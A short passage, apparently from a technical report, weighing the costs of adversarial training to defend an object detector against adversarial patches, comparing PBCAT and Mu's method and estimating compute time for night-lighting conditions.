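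Defending against patches may reduce clean accuracy only slightly, since PBCAT and Mu's method lowered it by 0.02 or less in their own tests. Computing time is a bigger obstacle for adversarial training with complete patches. Bayer and colleagues needed about three and a half hours to compute each patch. At that rate, computing three patches for each of four light levels, over five rounds, would take about 210 hours on the same computer, or almost nine days, before counting the time to retrain the detector. PBCAT's shortcut avoids most of that computation, so the least demanding first step is probably to add relit night pictures to its training data.
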